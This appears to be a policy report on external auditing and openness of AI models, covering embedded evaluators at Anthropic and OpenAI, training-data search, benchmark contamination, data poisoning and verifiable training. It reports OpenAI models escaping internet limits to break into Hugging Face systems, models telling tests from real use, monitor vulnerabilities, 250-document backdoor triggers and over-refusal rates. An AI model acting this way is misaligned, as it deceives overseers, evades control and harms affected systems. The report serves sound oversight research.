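Companies already let outsiders question models that stay on company computers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more access than this. A tester who sees only questions and answers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible questions, so finding no fault is weak evidence that none exists. An auditor with the weights can use the model's internal calculations to guide the search, and can train the model further to check whether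 it still has an ability that post-training taught it to conceal. Training data, code and the developer's own test results help the auditor work out where a fault came from. Casper and colleagues thought companies could allow all this without leaks, for example by letting auditors run analyses on the weights without being able to copy them.

Testing through outputs has since become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that some of the worst failures may happen while a company is using a model internally, long before release. In one such case in 2026, OpenAI models got round limits on their internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face,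 the model-sharing site. Apollo Research had an interest in the argument because it wanted to become an inspector, but the example supports it, since a test of the finished model would have come too late.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends putting evaluators inside the company, with access similar to that of employees who do the same kind of work. It describes two trials. In March 2026 one person from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer METR and another group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. The evaluators could not question the model involved, and they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that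 were often unreliable. Working on site evidently does little good if the company withholds the model or the evaluators have too little time.

### Which components are dangerous to publish

Fear of misuse is a much better reason for withholding some components than others. The weights carry most of the risk, because people who have them can remove the safeguards and run the model unmonitored. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, adds that these people can strip out the markers that identify AI-generated material. All of this requires a working copy of the model.

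*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that people need a model's weights to adapt it to a new purpose, and its training data and code to reproduce it from scratch. Tse and colleagues think that even running and adapting the largest open-weight models takes enough computing power and skill to concentrate the risk among well-resourced groups. Even fewer groups could afford to train such a model from published data and code.

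Publishing data and code still carries some risk. A dataset might contain hazardous technical material or people's private details, which a reader could use without any model. The code might help a well-funded company or government build its own powerful model sooner. As Zingg and colleagues warned, both data and code can also help people bypass the safeguards of a model they can already use.

The danger of misuse is a much stronger reason to show the weights only to inspectors than to keep the data and code from the public. To justify withholding data and code, companies have to rely more on privacy, copyright and trade secrets. Someone worried only about misuse could reasonably want a developer to publish its data and most of its code while keeping the weights private.

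Seger and colleagues asked developers and standards bodies to agree on when to release each component, based on the risks of different combinations. Three years later, Tse and colleagues reported that nobody had yet set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models.

### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to host outside evaluators on a continuing basis. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started receiving employee-like access. Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable for its decisions but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, including information about training, was commercially sensitive. It would instead show this material to evaluators, who would publish their evidence and conclusions.

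Anthropic chose METR for the job. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended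 on the redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company would not give the committee the full report or the missing information (White, 2026). White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off. METR had concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. Members of Parliament who want to legislate on the subject have to take much of this on trust.

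Redactions have mattered less in other assessments. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. This may be because a rival could learn more from how Anthropic speeds up its research than from how its agents misbehave.

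### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman also promised employee-level access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. OpenAI chose the organisations, and had already set out the areas it wanted outsiders to assess and the principles they should follow. Those principles include giving OpenAI time to fix problems before the assessors publish them, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026).

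The assessors may see much of what campaigners want published. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying the access covers checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, and discussions with the staff responsible. Each organisation receives only some of this, depending on its task. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards a model for successful results, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work.

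Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine OpenAI's controls. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

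Transluce has published its terms in the most detail, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI must approve each member of the team. For six weeks from early December, the team can use a handful of models and review selected internal tests, and OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access it requests. Transluce says this access is not "employee-like". OpenAI sees the report before publication and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce accepts no payment and will report which requests OpenAI declined.

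Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. This is a serious restriction, because the risks from internal models are one of the main reasons for putting evaluators inside a company. If Transluce found that an unreleased model was deceiving its developers, it could tell the committee but not the public.

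NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that AI safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised. Mowshowitz agreed that it did not meet Altman's pledge, but welcomed it because nobody had forced OpenAI to do anything.

### When the company sets the terms

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objected to Anthropic's plan a month before METR's team started. Gyges argued that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company, citing METR's own disclosure that some employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Anthropic can also revoke any authority METR has over it. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank supervisor's authority comes from the state, and the bank cannot end the arrangement if it dislikes the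 findings.

Using auditors more widely might not solve this problem. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that AI companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Charnock and colleagues note that an Illinois law requires large developers to retain an independent auditor every year. In both cases the developer hires the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to avoid offending the developer.

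Inspectors recognise the danger. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. Charnock and colleagues want companies to have only a narrow right to redact and evaluators to state whether the redactions affect their conclusions. If a company's board fails to deal with a serious concern, evaluators should be able to take it to a government. These rules would make voluntary inspection more useful, but a company could still withdraw from it.

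A regulator can inspect a model without depending on the company's consent. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model. The Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model if these are not enough to establish whether the developer is following the law, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole Union. For this, the Commission can request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts. It can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These enforcement powers apply from August 2026.

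Under these rules, the developer does not choose the inspector or have the final say over access, and the inspector can describe the model and also get it changed. However, officials must protect trade secrets and source code, so the public may still see little of the evidence.

The second part of the objection is that outsiders cannot repeat the inspectors' work. EconoTimes quotes Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, as saying that repeatable tests and expertise matter alongside access. When a model's weights are public, a researcher who doubts a result can run the test again. Tse and colleagues count the larger pool of people who can evaluate a public model among the benefits of openness. Outsiders cannot check METR's findings about Anthropic's research by repeating the work, because the evidence is not public.

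Supporters of structured access can reply that checking a finding requires a second team but not public access to the evidence. A regulator or parliamentary committee could appoint evaluators to examine the same evidence in confidence and publish whether they agree with METR. This seems a good answer in principle, but Anthropic's reply to Byrne shows that companies may not allow it voluntarily. Supporters can also point out that a company unwilling to share evidence with a parliamentary committee is very unlikely to publish it, so without private inspection, closed models would probably get no outside inspection.

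Most people also can't choose what inspectors look for. OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, and Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with similar subjects. Those priorities make sense for preventing disasters, but they don't help a novelist who wants to know whether a developer trained on their book, or a pharmacist who wants to know why a chatbot plays down a dangerous drug combination. If the training data were public, both could search it themselves. An inspector could search private data for them, but the novelist or pharmacist would first have to persuade a company, court or regulator to appoint one.

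## Whether published data and code reveal how a model behaves

If a developer published its training data, a novelist could search it for their book and get an answer in seconds. The same data would be much less helpful to a pharmacist who wanted to know why the developer's chatbot understates the risk of a dangerous drug combination, because that depends on how billions of documents together shaped the model's answers. Researchers have tried both kinds of inquiry on fully open models, mainly Ai2's OLMo and the Swiss Apertus, and have been far more successful at finding text in the data than at explaining a model's answers.

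### Searching for known text

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches all the data Ai2 used to train some of its models. For one version of OLMo 2, the data consists of 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion *tokens*, the small pieces of text that a model reads and predicts. A token is about three-quarters of an English word on average.

OlmoTrace uses an index that lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that begin there. To find a phrase, it checks the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats the process with the remaining half. About 42 such steps reduce 4.6 trillion entries to one. OlmoTrace takes about 4.5 seconds to compare a typical answer of about 460 tokens with all the training data.

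This kind of search could find the novelist's book, though it could miss a translation or a badly scanned copy.

Outsiders can also use the data to check some of what a developer says about a model. Developers usually state a knowledge cutoff, the date after which the model should have no information. Ai2 reports that researchers at Northeastern and Johns Hopkins universities used its models to study whether stated cutoffs match the information that models rely on. With a closed model, outsiders have to ask it about events from different months and infer the date from its answers. Published training data gives them a more reliable way to check those answers, although a web page collected in 2025 may repeat facts from 2019.

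### Test questions in the training data

Outsiders have also searched training data for questions from *benchmarks*, the standard tests whose scores developers report. Developers usually try to remove these questions by looking for matching text, but a reworded question can easily get past this filter.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for reworded test questions in the training data of Olmo 3, which Ai2 released in 2025. They searched all the post-training data and a random 1% of the pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text. They used a program to convert each passage into a list of numbers, with similar lists for passages with similar meanings. They then took the passages closest to each test question and asked another language model whether someone who had learned to solve the problem in a passage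 could also solve the test question.

The researchers found at least one such passage for every question in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of programming contest problems. For example, one MBPP question asks for a program that flattens a list containing other lists, and the training data included a program that does this with different names and a different method. The true share for CodeForces is probably higher, because the researchers checked only the closest matches in a small sample of the pretraining data.

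Olmo 3's post-training data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles that Ai2 had used to report the model's performance. The Olmo team has since corrected the error.

Standard filters would have caught very few of the reworded questions. Spiesberger and colleagues rebuilt the filters that Ai2, OpenAI and Anthropic described for various models and ran them on the matches. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the matches, and all the filters together removed about 11% of those from CodeForces and less than 1% of those from MBPP.

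The researchers then ran training experiments to test whether the reworded questions raise a model's scores, since the findings above don't show that they do. They used MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles such as short murder mysteries, because they had found no versions of its questions in the Olmo 3 data they searched. They trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions, and its accuracy on that half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%. The gain was just as large on the other half, which the model had not seen in any form. Training on passages merely similar to MuSR questions made almost no difference.

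Olmo 3 did not improve on a separate set of detective puzzles, which suggests that it got better at MuSR without getting better at solving mysteries in general. This evidence is weak, though, because the model did little better than guessing on those puzzles before and after.

In a more realistic experiment, the researchers mixed reworded questions into ordinary training examples at about the rate they had estimated from MBPP, four per 10,000 for each test question. After ten passes through the data, Olmo 3 scored 11.4 percentage points higher on unseen MuSR questions than a version trained without the reworded questions, partly because that version got worse during training. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models gained 9.9 and 11.4 points.

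The effect varied between benchmarks. Reworded ZebraLogic puzzles barely improved scores and sometimes lowered them. Reworded MBPP exercises raised Olmo 3's score on a different programming benchmark from 55% to 67%, which looks more like real learning than an inflated score.

The study makes a good case for publishing data, since nobody outside Ai2 could have found the test questions in Olmo 3's training data if that data were private. But only the search required the data. The researchers measured the effect on scores by training models, which worked equally well with Qwen, whose data is private. They did not establish how much of Olmo 3's published performance came from reworded questions. That would require training the model again without those questions.

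### From a matching phrase to a cause

Ai2 designed OlmoTrace to help people explore where a model may have learned to write an answer. When a user requests a trace, the tool finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data. It scores each phrase by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens, and keeps the phrases with the lowest scores as the most distinctive. Three tokens that each make up 0.001% of the training text score one in a quadrillion, so the tool would prefer them to three that each make up 1%, which score one in a million. For a 460-token answer, it keeps 23 phrases. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each phrase and ranks them by how many important words they share with the user's question and the model's answer.

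OlmoTrace can help users check facts. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. OlmoTrace found the same words in the training data, and the user could open the document, see which website it came from and decide whether to trust it. In another example, the model solved a math competition problem, and OlmoTrace found one line of the calculation in the post-training data. Someone who had taken the answer as evidence of original reasoning might reconsider after seeing that match.

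OlmoTrace did much worse when Simon Willison, a software developer, asked Olmo 3 for a conference biography. The model falsely wrote that Willison had co-founded a company called co:here and worked at Anthropic (Willison, 2025, *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*). The tool returned documents that had nothing to do with him. One matched the phrase "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in" but was about a different person in New York.

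OlmoTrace had worked as designed. It found some of the biography's stock phrases, which appear in many other biographies. The false statement about Anthropic may not appear in any document, because a model can produce it by combining Willison's name with the kind of employer that people in similar biographies often have. Willison could have searched the data for pages that mention both Willison and Anthropic. Any page that contained the error would be a plausible source. If no page did, Willison would have learned that the model had probably produced the error itself, but not why it named Anthropic.

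Small changes in wording can also defeat a search for exact phrases. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested whether OlmoTrace could find the source of code after its variables were renamed. OlmoTrace did well on passages of seven tokens, which rarely contained a renamed variable. On passages longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranked in the results. Each new name broke the passage into short fragments that occurred in many other programs.

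Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents OlmoTrace finds as causes of an answer. They also had an expert rate, from 0 to 3, how relevant the documents were to 98 conversations. Before some later improvements, the top document averaged 1.9 and the top five averaged 1.4. Even a perfect score would have shown only that a document was about the right subject, and the model might have written the same sentence without it.

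Researchers can try to identify which training documents caused an answer by using *influence functions*, which estimate how much the answer would change if a particular document counted for slightly more or less during training. Liu and colleagues think this method requires far too much computation to use on trillions of tokens.

### Comparing the stages of training

Researchers can also use published checkpoints, such as those from the Apertus 1.5 release, to look for causes. Xu and colleagues measured how often each version refused requests from the hard part of OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

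| Version tested | Refusals, 8-billion-parameter model | Refusals, 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| After training on example conversations | 3.6% | 2.9% |
| After training on tasks that a program can score | 7.6% | 24.7% |
| After training on preferred answers | 79.0% | 67.6% |
| After training on the charter | 81.5% | Stage not used |

A model could reasonably refuse some of the requests, so the figures do not measure how often Apertus is wrong to refuse. Most of the increase came when the developers trained the models on pairs of answers with the better one marked.

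Xu and colleagues write that they concentrated safety training in the last two stages, "most directly" in the one based on the charter. That stage added only 2.5 percentage points to the smaller model's refusal rate, so someone who had only read about the training would probably have blamed the wrong stage for the refusals.

The method for choosing the preferred answers could also mislead a reader. For the smaller model, the developers had another language model score Apertus's answers for helpfulness alone. Refusals rose tenfold after this training, though a reader might expect them to fall, possibly because the scoring model counted a refusal as helpful whenever a request sounded dangerous. In the team's earlier tests, the scoring model had agreed with the benchmarks' labels in more than 90% of comparisons between safer and less safe answers.

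An investigator could test that explanation by repeating the stage without the refusals that the scoring model had preferred. This would take some work, because the smaller model learned from answers it generated during the stage. A dataset collected beforehand would not contain those answers, so the investigator would have to run the code to produce them.

Otroshi Shahreza (2026), an outside researcher, used the same checkpoints in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* to test whether successive versions of Apertus 1.5 would protect confidential information in an operator's system prompt. Later stages of post-training did not consistently make the model safer. A customer who could test only the finished model might find the same weakness but could not tell whether the developers had introduced it, reduced it or left it unchanged.

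Comparing checkpoints shows when a behaviour appeared, which is often the first thing a developer needs to know, but it reveals less about why. The effect of a training stage also depends on the model it starts from. Training on tasks that a program can score raised refusals by about 4 points in the smaller Apertus model and by about 22 in the larger one, so a finding from one model may not apply to another in the same family.

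### Behaviour with no visible source

Apertus 1.5 also sometimes names another company as its creator, especially in languages with little training data, which Apertus 1.0 did not do. Its developers have not been able to trace the cause. Xu and colleagues checked the post-training data carefully and found nothing in it that gave the model another company's identity.

Finding sentences in the pretraining data that name other chatbots' makers would not be enough to explain the mistake. The web is full of text that other chatbots wrote, some of which names their makers, so anyone could search the data for such sentences and would probably find many. But Apertus 1.5 is a further-trained version of Apertus 1.0, which had also learned from web text and did not make the mistake.

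Xu and colleagues suggest that the model may have picked up the identity from text that never mentions it. They cite Ziqian Zhong, who found that a model can adopt another model's identity from that model's answers, even after every reference to the identity has been removed. They also cite experiments by Cloud and colleagues on what those researchers call *subliminal learning*.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe how those experiments worked. The researchers told one model, the teacher, that it loved cats, then asked it to continue sequences of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything else and trained a second model, the student, on the rest. The student became more likely to name cats as its favourite animal, even though a person who read all of its training data would have seen only numbers.

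Nief and colleagues repeated the experiments and argue that the effect is fragile. It depended on LoRA, a training method that saves computation by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of additional ones. The effect was strongest when that set was medium-sized, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. In one experiment, the student of a teacher model with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% without a system prompt. Before training, the figure was 9%.

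This makes subliminal learning a less convincing explanation for Apertus's mistakes, at least if the signals came from the pretraining data. Developers adjust all the weights during pretraining, and they don't put the same system prompt in front of every web page.

Another study found a similar effect in a more ordinary kind of training, in which developers train small models on the answers of larger ones, as they often do. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, made two versions of a Qwen model that differed only in how willing they were to risk harming people when an assigned goal conflicted with people's safety. Both versions then answered the same science and reasoning questions. The researchers kept only correct answers, and the resulting data contained no harmful requests or refusals. They used the two sets of answers to train smaller models from Alibaba, which makes Qwen, and from other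 developers.

The smaller models learned how cautious to be from their teachers, as well as science. Tang and Yen tested them as managers who had to choose between meeting a goal and avoiding a risk to people. A small Qwen model avoided the harmful choice in 59% of cases if it had learned from the cautious teacher and in 31% if it had learned from the other. For a small IBM model, the figures were 52% and 28%.

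An auditor comparing the two sets of answers would have found correct solutions in both. Tang and Yen could find part of the difference only because they had both teachers. They marked each word in the answers where the other teacher would have continued differently. These words made up about 2% of the text and were mostly ordinary ones such as "how" and "rather". When they left those words out of the training, the gap shrank by 59% for the IBM model and 29% for the Qwen model. The effect remained after a third model rewrote the answers.

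The effect was weaker when the teachers were versions of a Mistral model, and the small IBM model barely changed. None of the small models became consistently more or less likely to refuse harmful requests. Deliberate training had also produced the differences between these teachers, so differences between ordinary teachers may matter less.

Still, the experiment suggests that a list of the models that generated the training data can be more informative than the text itself. An auditor who knew that a developer had used a reckless teacher model would know to test the student model for recklessness, but would find no reason for concern in the teacher model's physics answers.

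### Too much text to read

Even a reader who could recognise the relevant text would be unlikely to come across it. The Apertus team trained version 1.0 on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words at the usual ratio of words to tokens in English. One person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need about 86,000 years to finish, and a thousand people dividing the text between them would need about 86 years.

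Computers can scan text much faster than people can read it, and developers already run filters over every document. But someone has to specify what a filter should look for, and automated checks miss things even when the instructions are clear. The language model that checked Olmo 3's data for reworded test questions missed 30% of one type of CodeForces match that the researchers had identified by hand. Zingg and colleagues conclude that training data is too large to inspect in enough depth, either by hand or with automated tools.

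This would matter less if only large amounts of bad data could affect a model. Researchers used to assume that poisoning a model required controlling a fixed share of its training data, such as 0.1%, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025).

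In one study, researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. The documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared and behave normally otherwise. One hundred documents did not work, but 250 worked for every size of model, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

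The experiment is limited because producing gibberish is a crude and fairly harmless effect, and the largest model was small by current standards. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. However, the number of poisoned documents also mattered more than their share of the data when the researchers poisoned the later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.

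Suppose an auditor wants to find 250 bad documents in a collection of 10 billion and reads a random sample of one million. One document in 40 million is bad, so the auditor has about a 2.5% chance of seeing even one, and might not recognise it. To have an even chance of seeing one, the auditor would need to read about 28 million documents, which would take more than 50 years at one minute each.

Published data is much more useful once the auditor knows what to look for. Suppose customers notice that a certain phrase makes a chatbot talk nonsense. An auditor with an index like OlmoTrace's could search for the phrase and find all 250 poisoned pages within seconds, provided the pages contain it. The auditor could then see which websites the pages came from and warn other developers who collect data from the same sites. If the data were closed, only the developer could do this.

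Willison considers the poisoning study a strong reason to publish training data. That is right for investigations that start from a known symptom, but publication offers much less protection before anyone has noticed one, because an auditor doesn't know which phrase the attacker chose. Testing the model has the same weakness, since a tester is very unlikely to type that phrase by accident.

Open models also helped researchers study poisoning. Souly and colleagues ran some of their experiments on Pythia, which is fully open. They loaded a checkpoint from halfway through training, changed the data that came next and watched what happened. This gives stronger evidence about causes than any search of the training data can, because the researchers changed the data themselves. It also took far less computing than training a new model from scratch. An outsider could use the same method to test a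 suspected cause of an ordinary fault, provided the cause was specific enough to add or remove.

### Predicting what a model will do

Even someone who found all the relevant documents would often be unable to predict a model's answers. For example, Otroshi Shahreza asked Apertus 1.5 and other models, in six languages, about a programme in which the Swiss foundation Pro Juventute took about 600 Yenish children from their families between 1926 and 1973. The programme's official name describes it as relief work for "children of the road".

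Most of the models described a children's charity when the question used the official name. The smaller Apertus model mostly described the forced removals when asked what had happened to Yenish children. It had evidently learned the facts in training, but whether it stated them depended on the wording of the question. A historian who found accurate accounts of the removals in the training data might reasonably have expected the model to repeat them in answer to either question.

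The two Apertus models also behaved differently, although the developers had pretrained them on much of the same text. The smaller model failed to describe the removals properly in 75% of its answers, and the larger one in 22%. Otroshi Shahreza found this by asking each model 72 questions, which would also have been possible with a closed model.

The pharmacist would also have to question the chatbot, but training data could help them choose the questions. For instance, if they searched the data and found old web pages that described the combination as safe, they could use the wording of those pages in their questions.

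Published data is therefore most reliable for checking whether the data contains a particular text. Together with code and checkpoints, it can sometimes show at what point in training a behaviour arose. It seldom shows what a model will do, so outsiders still have to test the model itself.

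## Whether the system in use is the one that was published

Suppose an investigator searches a model's published training data for a novelist's book and doesn't find it. That clears the developer only if it trained the model on the data it published. Similarly, if a tester asks the published model about a dangerous drug combination and gets a proper warning, that should reassure patients only if their chatbot runs the same model in the same way. Outsiders have trouble confirming either condition, and publishing data and code helps much less with the second than publishing weights does.

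### Why retraining gives different weights

The natural way to check a developer's account of its training is to run the published code on the published data and compare the new weights with the published ones. Few organisations could afford this, and the weights would not match even if the developer's account were true, mainly because of rounding.

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, a computer that keeps three digits and adds 0.4 to 100 rounds the result down to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds up to 101.

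Training consists largely of very long sums. Chips split each sum into parts that they add at the same time, and different chips split it differently. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) explain in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* that even delays in fetching numbers from memory can change the order of addition. A different order can change the total by a tiny amount, and these differences build up because every training step starts from the weights that the last one produced. Two models trained on different chips can end up equally accurate overall and still give very different predictions.

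Most training software has a setting that makes results repeatable on one machine, but *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) points out that this doesn't help an auditor with different hardware. Different chips also produce different random numbers from the same starting value, and changing the number of chips can change the order in which the model receives its data.

An auditor who retrains a model and gets different weights can't tell whether the developer lied. Accepting weights that are close is also risky. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a hidden trigger, and a developer could blame rounding for any small difference in the weights.

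### Proving how a model was trained

Researchers have proposed four ways around this problem. The oldest is *proof-of-learning*. The developer saves checkpoints during training and records which data it used between them. A verifier reruns the training between some of the checkpoints and accepts the record if the resulting weights are close enough to the saved ones. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) reported that faking such a record would take at least as much work as training the model.

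*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports that later researchers found ways to fake a proof of training with little computation. The verifier has to tolerate small differences caused by rounding, and a forger can exploit that tolerance. A revised version fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, and tests whether each checkpoint has memorized the text it was just trained on. Its designers tested it against individual attacks but not combinations of them. Srivastava and colleagues add that models may not always memorize recent data as the test assumes.

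A *zero-knowledge proof of training* would remove the need for tolerance. The developer produces a mathematical proof that running a particular algorithm on a particular dataset gave a particular set of weights. Anyone can check the proof, which reveals neither the data nor the weights, so a company could in principle prove how it trained a closed model.

The difficulty is that the proof takes so long to produce. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step, on 16 images, for an image-recognition network called VGG-11. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of about 15 minutes for the same system. Even at that rate, a run of 80,000 such steps would take more than two years to prove, and each step in training a language model involves far more computation.

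Liang and colleagues propose a less demanding method, which proves a model's test result instead of its training. The developer first publishes a code that commits it to one set of weights. The auditor then chooses the test questions, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them, and the developer proves what the committed model scored. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. This could help a regulator test a private model without seeing its weights, but it provides no evidence about the data or code that produced them.

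*Verifiable training* is an attempt to repeat the run exactly. In Srivastava and colleagues' version, the developer calculates with extra digits and rounds after each intermediate result, which removes most discrepancies. Occasionally two chips still round in different directions. One might get 2.4999 and round down to 2, while the other gets 2.5001 and rounds up to 3. The developer therefore records which way it rounded in borderline cases, and the auditor copies those choices.

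Both sides also compute a *hash* of each checkpoint, a short string that changes if anything in the file changes. If their final hashes differ, they compare the hashes from halfway through training, then from the middle of whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on. In a run with 80,000 checkpoints, about 17 comparisons would find the first one where the hashes differ. A judge could then repeat only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it, and see who was wrong without trusting either side. A developer that refuses to hand over a hash fails the audit.

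Srivastava and colleagues got exact matches across three types of Nvidia chip, but only on two small models, the larger with 117 million parameters. The auditor also has to repeat the entire training run, which would be too expensive for a leading model.

Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn spread that work among many people. Gensyn pools computers from many owners to train models, so it has a commercial interest in checking work done by strangers. The team trained Open-1B, a 1.6-billion-parameter model, using software that adds numbers in the same order on every supported machine. The software also generates the same random numbers everywhere and keeps the data in the same order however many chips are used. Anyone with an ordinary computer can repeat one of the 80,957 pretraining steps and check that the result matches Gensyn's to the last bit.

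This exactness made training about five times slower than a well-optimised ordinary run on the same machines. Partly for that reason, Gensyn trained the model on 400 billion tokens, a tenth of what Ai2 used for a comparable OLMo model. Gensyn's model averaged 25.4 on standard tests, against 31.9 for the OLMo model.

Auditors would have to repeat nearly every training step to reliably catch a developer who tampered with just one. If they repeated a random 1% of the steps, they would have a 1% chance of finding it. They also need Gensyn's proprietary software to repeat the steps. Open-1B has had only pretraining, whereas most of the Apertus models' refusals came from post-training.

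The last method, *attested training*, relies on special chips with a sealed area that the computer's owner can't tamper with from outside. When training starts, the chip computes a hash of the code in that area and signs it with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The training code adds hashes of the data it reads and the weights it produces. An outsider can compare this signed report with the published code, data and weights, and any substitution will show up as a mismatch.

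Outsiders then have to trust the chip maker instead of the developer, and trust that nobody has broken into the sealed area. Srivastava and colleagues warn that if an attacker extracts the key from even one chip, the guarantee no longer holds. Zingg and colleagues report that the method has worked so far only for small models and for further training of existing ones, though newer chips may soon remove that limit.

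They also argue that the public gets the full benefit only if the model is published, since people need the code, data and weights to compare with the report. An inspector with private access to a closed model's files could presumably make the same comparison, but the public would have to trust the inspector.

None of these methods works yet for the most capable models, so people who study the data published with a large open model still have to trust that the developer trained the model on it.

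Outsiders can sometimes detect a developer's false account of its training data without formal proof. Researchers have extracted passages of training text from models, even closed ones, by questioning them. If a model could recite long passages of a novel that appeared nowhere in its published data, that would be evidence against the developer's account. But models don't memorise all their training text, so failing to extract such passages proves little.

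Even a perfect proof would not rule out a hidden trigger, because a developer could put the poisoned documents in the data it publishes and every check would pass. It could even poison a model by manipulating the order of harmless documents. Zingg and colleagues suggest that a developer could publish a hash of its whole dataset in advance, then use random numbers from a public source to select the documents and their order. A dishonest developer would then need to add more poisoned documents to be sure that enough were selected, which might make them easier to find.

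### When the service runs something else

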